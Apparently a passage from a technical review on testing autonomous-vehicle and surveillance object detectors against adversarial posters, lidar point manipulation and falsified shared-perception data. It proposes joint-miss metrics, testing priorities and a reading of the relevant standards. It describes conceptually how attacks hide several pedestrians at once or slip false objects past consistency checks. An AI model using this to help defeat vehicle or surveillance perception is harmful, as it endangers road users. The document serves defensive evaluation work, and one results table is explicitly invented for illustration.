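The method's weakness is that the car judges other cars' reports against its own view, but needs those reports most where it can't see. A truthful report of the pedestrian behind the van would also differ from what the car sees. If the car tolerates such differences, an attacker can hide false data among them. *GCP* (2025) presents an attack that does this by targeting the car's blind areas, and a defence that checks whether the reported objects move consistently over time. This check should expose an object that jumps about, but an attacker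 could report a fake object that moves like a real car.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2024) demonstrates attacks that add or remove objects in real time and proposes a different check. The vehicles exchange maps of free and occupied areas. If one vehicle reports a car in a place that another can see is empty, at least one of the reports is wrong. The check needs at least one honest vehicle with a view of that place, which may be hard to find on a quiet road.

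All these methods detect a vehicle that disagrees with the rest, so they work when one vehicle sends false data but not when the scene itself has been altered to fool the detectors. If three cars with the same detector pass the same adversarial poster and all miss the pedestrians beside it, the cars agree and the methods miss the attack.

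## What a robustness evaluation should cover

Few of the tests described so far would show whether one poster could make a car miss everyone on a crossing. Most attack a single object or average errors over a whole test set, and the closed-loop tests rarely record which objects the detector missed together. To test for this, testers need to attack groups of objects, count how many the detector misses at the same moment, and check that the poster caused those misses.

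### Choosing what to test

The driving task should come first, because it determines which objects are relevant and by when the detector has to find them. Suppose the car has to stop for four pedestrians on a crossing. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate the distance a car needs to stop, in metres, as

d = s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

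where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 48 km/h, with a reaction time of one second, the car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). A test that films only the last 30 metres would include the decisive moment on a dry road but not on a wet one.

Vassilev and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, apply the formula to a single stop sign. The perception system passes if the average confidence of several detectors reaches a set threshold while the car is still farther than d from the sign. For the crossing, the detector would pass if, before the car came within d, it found enough of the pedestrians for the car to stop.

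An evaluation should limit the attacker to something a person could do, such as hanging one poster of a given size on one wall. A limit on pixel changes is less suitable because the result depends partly on whether the limit applies to each pixel or to the total change. Testers should try several poster sizes and report what the attacker knew and how many queries the attack used. The attack in *Agent-OBJ* succeeded far more often with more queries, so a test that stops early can make a system look safer than it is.

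The attack also needs an aim. If it simply tries to hide as many objects as possible, it may hide the small parked cars in the background, which are easy, and leave the pedestrians detected. Four aims seem worth testing:

| Aim of the attack | Reason to test it |
|---|---|
| Hide one object | It allows comparison with published attacks |
| Hide the most critical set | These are the misses most likely to kill someone |
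| Hide every object | It shows whether anything survives when the whole view fails |
| Give several objects false labels that fit together | Context checks are much worse at catching these than one odd label |

Testers can't try every set of objects, but in a scene with 30 objects they can find one dangerous set with 31 runs of the planner. They start by deleting all 30 objects from the correct list, so that the planner drives on and would hit somebody. Then they put the objects back one at a time, deleting an object again only if restoring it makes the plan safe. The objects still missing at the end form a set in which every miss is necessary for the crash. When five pedestrians cross together, the procedure returns those five.

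When a scene contains more than one danger, the result can depend on the order. If a cyclist elsewhere is also in the car's path, the procedure may return the cyclist alone or the five pedestrians, so testers should repeat it in different orders. The procedure also assumes that detecting one more object never makes a plan worse, which is false for the car that noticed an obstacle late and swerved into a nearby object it had not detected. To find such cases, testers still need to remove objects in pairs and delay some detections.

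An evaluation should expose every sensor on the car to the same physical object at the same time. Testers can then report how often each sensor misses pedestrians, how often all the sensors miss them at once, and how often that would happen if the errors were independent. Radar deserves particular attention because the attack experiments on redundant sensors did not include it.

An attack should last as long in the test as it would on the street. A poster stays in place during the whole approach, while someone shining a lamp may keep it up for only a second or two. The test must also include the tracker, since it can bridge short gaps in detection.

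To measure the effect of crowding, testers should add pedestrians one by one to the same scene without changing the poster. The earlier detector experiments did not do this. Testers should separately vary the number of irrelevant objects, which don't change what the car ought to do, but whose boxes can slow the tracker or fill the limited places in a defence like AdROD.

### Counting what fails together

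Suppose testers film six scenes for two seconds each at ten frames per second, with four relevant pedestrians in each scene. The detector then has 80 chances per scene to find a pedestrian. The results in this table are invented.

| Scene | Misses with the adversarial poster, of 80 | Most pedestrians missed in one frame | Longest gap shared by the same two pedestrians | Most missed in one frame with a random poster |
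|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 frames | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 0 frames | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 3 frames | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 frames | 0 |
| 5 | 48 | 4 | 12 frames | 1 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 1 frame | 1 |

The detector misses 96 of 480 chances to detect an object, so its recall is 80%. That figure doesn't show that in scene 5 the detector misses all four pedestrians for 1.2 seconds. At 48 km/h, the car travels 16 metres in that time.

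An evaluation can show this by reporting the joint-loss rate, J_k, which is the share of scenes with at least one frame in which the detector misses k or more relevant objects. Here J₁ is 83%, J₂ is 50% and J₄ is 17%. J_k should exclude scenes with fewer than k relevant objects, because the detector cannot miss k objects in them.

J_k alone can mislead because brief simultaneous misses are common. If the detector missed each pedestrian in 20% of frames and every miss were independent, 98% of two-second clips would contain a frame with at least two pedestrians missing. That is nearly twice the J₂ in the table, but a tracker would bridge almost all of these gaps. J₂ would be even higher for longer clips, even with the same detector.

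The longest shared gap, which is the longest run of consecutive frames in which the detector misses the same k objects, solves most of this problem. In scene 6, the detector misses two pedestrians in each of six frames but alternates between two pairs, so the tracker can probably keep track of all four. In scene 5, it misses the same pedestrians for 12 frames in a row. A useful summary is the share of scenes in which the detector misses the same two pedestrians for at least one second, which is 17% here. The right time limit depends on the car's speed and how long the tracker retains objects that the detector misses.

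It also helps to compare the rate of joint misses with the rate expected if errors were independent. The detector misses all four pedestrians in 12 of the 120 frames, or 10%. With a 20% miss rate and independent errors, the figure would be 0.16%.

Testers should report the worst scene's recall beside the average, in this case 40% beside 80%. The worst of a thousand scenes will look bad partly by chance, so they should rerun it with new random settings before drawing conclusions. If none of 100 independently chosen scenes shows a joint failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Filming more frames of the same scenes doesn't lower that limit much.

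If these counts include both vanished and mislabelled pedestrians as lost, an evaluation still needs a score such as APloc to distinguish the two. The table was built to include only relevant pedestrians. In a real test set, evaluators would have to use the criticality measures or the planner to select the relevant pedestrians.

### Was it really the attack?

The simplest control is to run the same scenes without the poster. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) leaves out objects that the detector had already missed on clean data when calculating an attack's success. Otherwise, the detector's ordinary errors would count as successes for the attack.

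An attack and the detector's ordinary errors can together cause a joint failure. Suppose that two pedestrians cross side by side and the detector would miss one of them even without an adversarial poster. If the poster hides the other, the attack has caused only one miss, but the car detects neither pedestrian. An evaluation should therefore report both the misses caused by the attack and all misses that occurred during it.

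A random poster of the same size, hung in the same place, controls for the space the poster covers and the distraction it adds. In the invented table, the detector also misses two pedestrians in scene 3 with the random poster, so that scene is weak evidence that the adversarial pattern matters. Excluding that scene lowers J₂ from 50% to 33%. Testers should use several random posters, since a single one may be unusually harmless or harmful.

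An evaluation should include natural faults so that testers can compare their effects with those of an attack. Poor light, for example from fog or a low sun, affected the detectors in Vassilev and colleagues' study most, and performance also dropped when hidden objects and bad weather coincided. Testers should therefore test the poster alone, the fog alone and both together. If low sun makes the detector miss all four pedestrians as often as the poster does, a defence that only removes posters would leave the more frequent danger in place.

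Testers should use current detectors and shouldn't assume that the most accurate one is also the most robust (see the lidar results below). Adding a new model to a test has become easier. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework published in October, needs only a small loader or adapter for each new lidar model or dataset, and can then run attacks that shift, remove or add points.

An evaluation should also test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. The context checks looked good until they were tested this way, and so far only AdROD's own designers have attacked it. Ideally, people who did not build the defence should try to break it, with enough time to adapt their methods.

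### Testing a surveillance system

In a surveillance test, the errors that matter depend on the system's purpose, because there is no stopping distance and usually no planner to judge them by. A test of an intruder alarm should report how often it detects none of the people who enter. A test of a headcount should report missed people separately from people counted twice, since the two errors can cancel out in the total.

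A surveillance test should also last longer than a driving test, which can end when the car has stopped, because a surveillance system may follow somebody through a building for an hour and keep the record for months. Testers should follow whole visits from camera to camera and count lost tracks and swapped identities separately. If several cameras run the same software, testers should record how often all of them miss the same person and compare this with the product of their individual miss rates, as with a car's sensors.

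An attacker can tailor a pattern to a fixed camera's background, so a test that uses backgrounds the attacker hasn't seen could be too easy. Natural controls should include crowds, umbrellas, and the dirt and darkness that affect badly maintained cameras. The evaluation should report false alarms per day, because an operator who gets fifty a day will probably stop checking them.

Finally, evaluators should state in their results whom detection is meant to protect, because the dispute over number-plate cameras shows that some people do not consider evasion a failure.

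### Three recent proposals

Gupta and Passerone propose the broadest plan, which covers accuracy, weather and lighting, attacks, safety in simulated driving, and practical limits such as computing time and energy use. Their protocol would fix the model, the severity of each disturbance, the random settings, the attacker's knowledge and budget, the defences or backup systems, and the number of trials. They also ask for curves that show how performance declines as conditions worsen, instead of one score at one severity.

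The plan, which covers only vehicles, would test sudden events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle or an approaching emergency vehicle. It includes collision rates and emergency braking, which most attack papers leave out. Gupta and Passerone propose it as future work and have not run it. Its measures do not include the loss of several objects at the same moment. Adding J_k and the shared gap would take little extra work, because the tests would already record every detection.

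In July 2026, Chandorkar and colleagues published a framework that covers five factors: the density of lidar points on an object, its distance from the car, whether the altered points lie near its surface or deeper inside, wrong classes, and errors in the box's position, size and direction. They used it to test two older and two newer lidar detectors on the nuScenes and Waymo datasets, with four attacks that use knowledge of the model and one that doesn't.

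The table shows part of the nuScenes results. The clean score is mAP, and the other figures are the relative fall in average precision, in per cent. "People" stands for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

| Detector | Clean score | Points shifted, cars | Points shifted, people | Points added, cars | Points added, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older) | 35.9 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 85.4 | 36.5 |
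| CenterPoint (older) | 58.0 | 65.5 | 85.8 | 3.9 | 21.9 |
| PillarNeSt (newer) | 66.9 | 20.2 | 38.9 | 32.2 | 54.8 |
| FocalFormer3D (newer) | 70.5 | 38.9 | 81.5 | 7.8 | 31.8 |

FocalFormer3D was the most accurate detector on clean data, but it lost more than four-fifths of its average precision on people when an attack shifted the lidar points. PointPillars was the most robust to that attack but did worst on cars when an attack added points. A benchmark with only one of these attacks would have ranked the detectors quite differently.

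The errors were mainly missed objects. Being close to the car did little to protect an object from attacks that shift points or disturb the detector's internal features. Both findings matter for driving, and neither would have been visible from mAP. Chandorkar and colleagues tried only one black-box attack, a weak one that lowered average precision by at most 2.6%, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that the models are robust to black-box attacks.

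The proposed explanation for FocalFormer3D's weakness is that the detector relates distant parts of the scene to each other, so disturbed points in one place may affect how it represents objects elsewhere. If so, one disturbance could cause joint failure by hiding several road users at once. The framework doesn't measure this because it averages over objects. It also leaves out cameras, radar and the car's response.

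The third proposal deals with natural illusions. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents LanEvil++, which tests whether shadows, reflections, road damage and traffic mislead lane-detection systems. It has 14 types of illusion, each at five levels of severity, in 94 simulated scenes. The researchers chose the types partly from American and British crash records, which is a good way to avoid including disturbances just because they are easy to simulate.

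Zhang and colleagues compared each kind of illusion with an undisturbed version of the scene. Illusions lowered the accuracy of conventional lane detectors by 5.27% on average and their F1 score by 10.49%. Shadows reduced accuracy the most, by 7.20%. These average drops are modest, but when OpenPilot and another driving system encountered illusions in simulation, some runs ended in accidents.

LanEvil++ deliberately excludes adversarial attacks. It changes one factor at a time, which makes the cause of an error clear but doesn't test combinations, such as a shadow and a poster appearing together. Because it evaluates driving based on lane perception, it can't replace a test that counts the pedestrians a system fails to detect.

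### What standards and laws require

Car makers can use two international standards. One, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun making a detector miss a pedestrian. It accounts for the possibility that weaknesses in several components are dangerous only in combination, which is close to the idea of joint failure. However, it excludes cybersecurity threats, so it does not require a test with a deliberate attacker.

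ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, addresses unsafe behaviour in series-production road vehicles caused by inadequate outputs and other errors of their AI. Its scope does not specifically mention attacks or correlated errors. A worked example from the standards body BSI concentrates on functional weaknesses in one component, a traffic-sign detector, and assumes that engineers deal with computer hardware faults elsewhere. This division of work is practical, but if each detector has its own safety argument, engineers could overlook a cause that disables the sign detector and the pedestrian detector together. Neither the standard nor the example covers surveillance cameras on buildings.

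The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers attacks on vehicles and applies to most road vehicles with an electronic control unit. Before approval, the manufacturer must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment covering the vehicle's parts and their interactions, protect against the risks it finds, and test whether the protection works. The listed threats include interference with sensors and false messages that make one sender look like many vehicles, which is a danger for cars that share detections.

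The regulation leaves it to manufacturers and authorities to decide what counts as "appropriate and sufficient testing". An adversarial poster could count as interference with a sensor or as another relevant risk, but a manufacturer might argue that it doesn't threaten the electronics. The duty to consider interactions gives an authority grounds to ask about correlated errors, but the regulation sets no limit on them. UNECE also requires vehicles to log data that helps investigators analyse attempted attacks. If the logs include enough sensor data, they could help investigators distinguish an attack on perception from an ordinary fault.

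A separate UN regulation on automated driving, No. 185, is close to adoption. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the vote in June. According to a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. It covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled ones, but not surveillance.

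According to a co-chair of the drafting group, cited in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass marks. Whether anyone examines joint failures will therefore depend largely on what the authorities accept in a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Britain pointed out in September that some requirements in the regulation have no matching provisions for assessment.

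The details are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that manufacturers who identify a cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit should report it, in line with Regulation 155. In October, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through a company's internal processes, without AI-specific test procedures for each product or new approvals after each model update. This would save a great deal of work, but an update can give every car in a fleet the same new weakness, so an authority that accepts this approach should at least require the manufacturer to repeat the joint-failure tests.

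The EU AI Act is the only one of these texts that covers surveillance. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, with measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause errors. It also requires resilience to faults and lists redundancy as a way to achieve it, but does not require the redundant parts to fail independently. Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved cars, which come under the EU's vehicle law instead.

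These duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in effect since 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for biometric systems. A camera network that identifies people by their faces would probably have to comply. One that only counts people or reads number plates may fall outside the high-risk categories, depending on its use.

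### What to test first

Testing every combination of these conditions may be impractical. An evaluation with three levels of attacker knowledge, three poster sizes, four aims, three combinations of sensors, two durations, four densities and five driving tasks would have 4,320 combinations. Testing each in 100 scenes would require 432,000 runs, which would take a single computer more than eight years at ten minutes per run. Vassilev and colleagues similarly note that training data is slow and expensive to collect and label, and that covering every situation is inherently difficult.

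The objection is much stronger for physical tests than for simulated ones. A hundred computers could finish the simulated tests in about a month, but each physical test needs a road, a car and dummies for the pedestrians, and bad weather can delay it.

But testers can prioritize combinations by deleting objects from the correct list, which takes only a few planner runs and no attack. If the car still stops safely when a certain set is missing, testers can postpone attacks that only hide that set. If the car would hit somebody, they can check in simulation whether one poster could hide the whole set, and save the physical tests for the sets where it can. Under Regulation 155, approval authorities already do something similar by testing a sample of the security measures and concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated as high.

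Testing the most critical sets first makes sense because a test programme may run out of money at any point, and it will at least have examined the failures that could kill several people. A programme that starts with whatever the standard datasets contain may spend most of its budget on parked cars.

The ranking may miss dangerous sets of objects because it depends on the planner and on the scenes that testers thought to include. An attacker can look for what they left out, and a new version of the planner may react to a different set. Testers should therefore spend part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, on randomly chosen scenes and sets of objects. If these tests reveal a dangerous set ranked near the bottom, the testers should correct the ranking before spending the rest of the budget.
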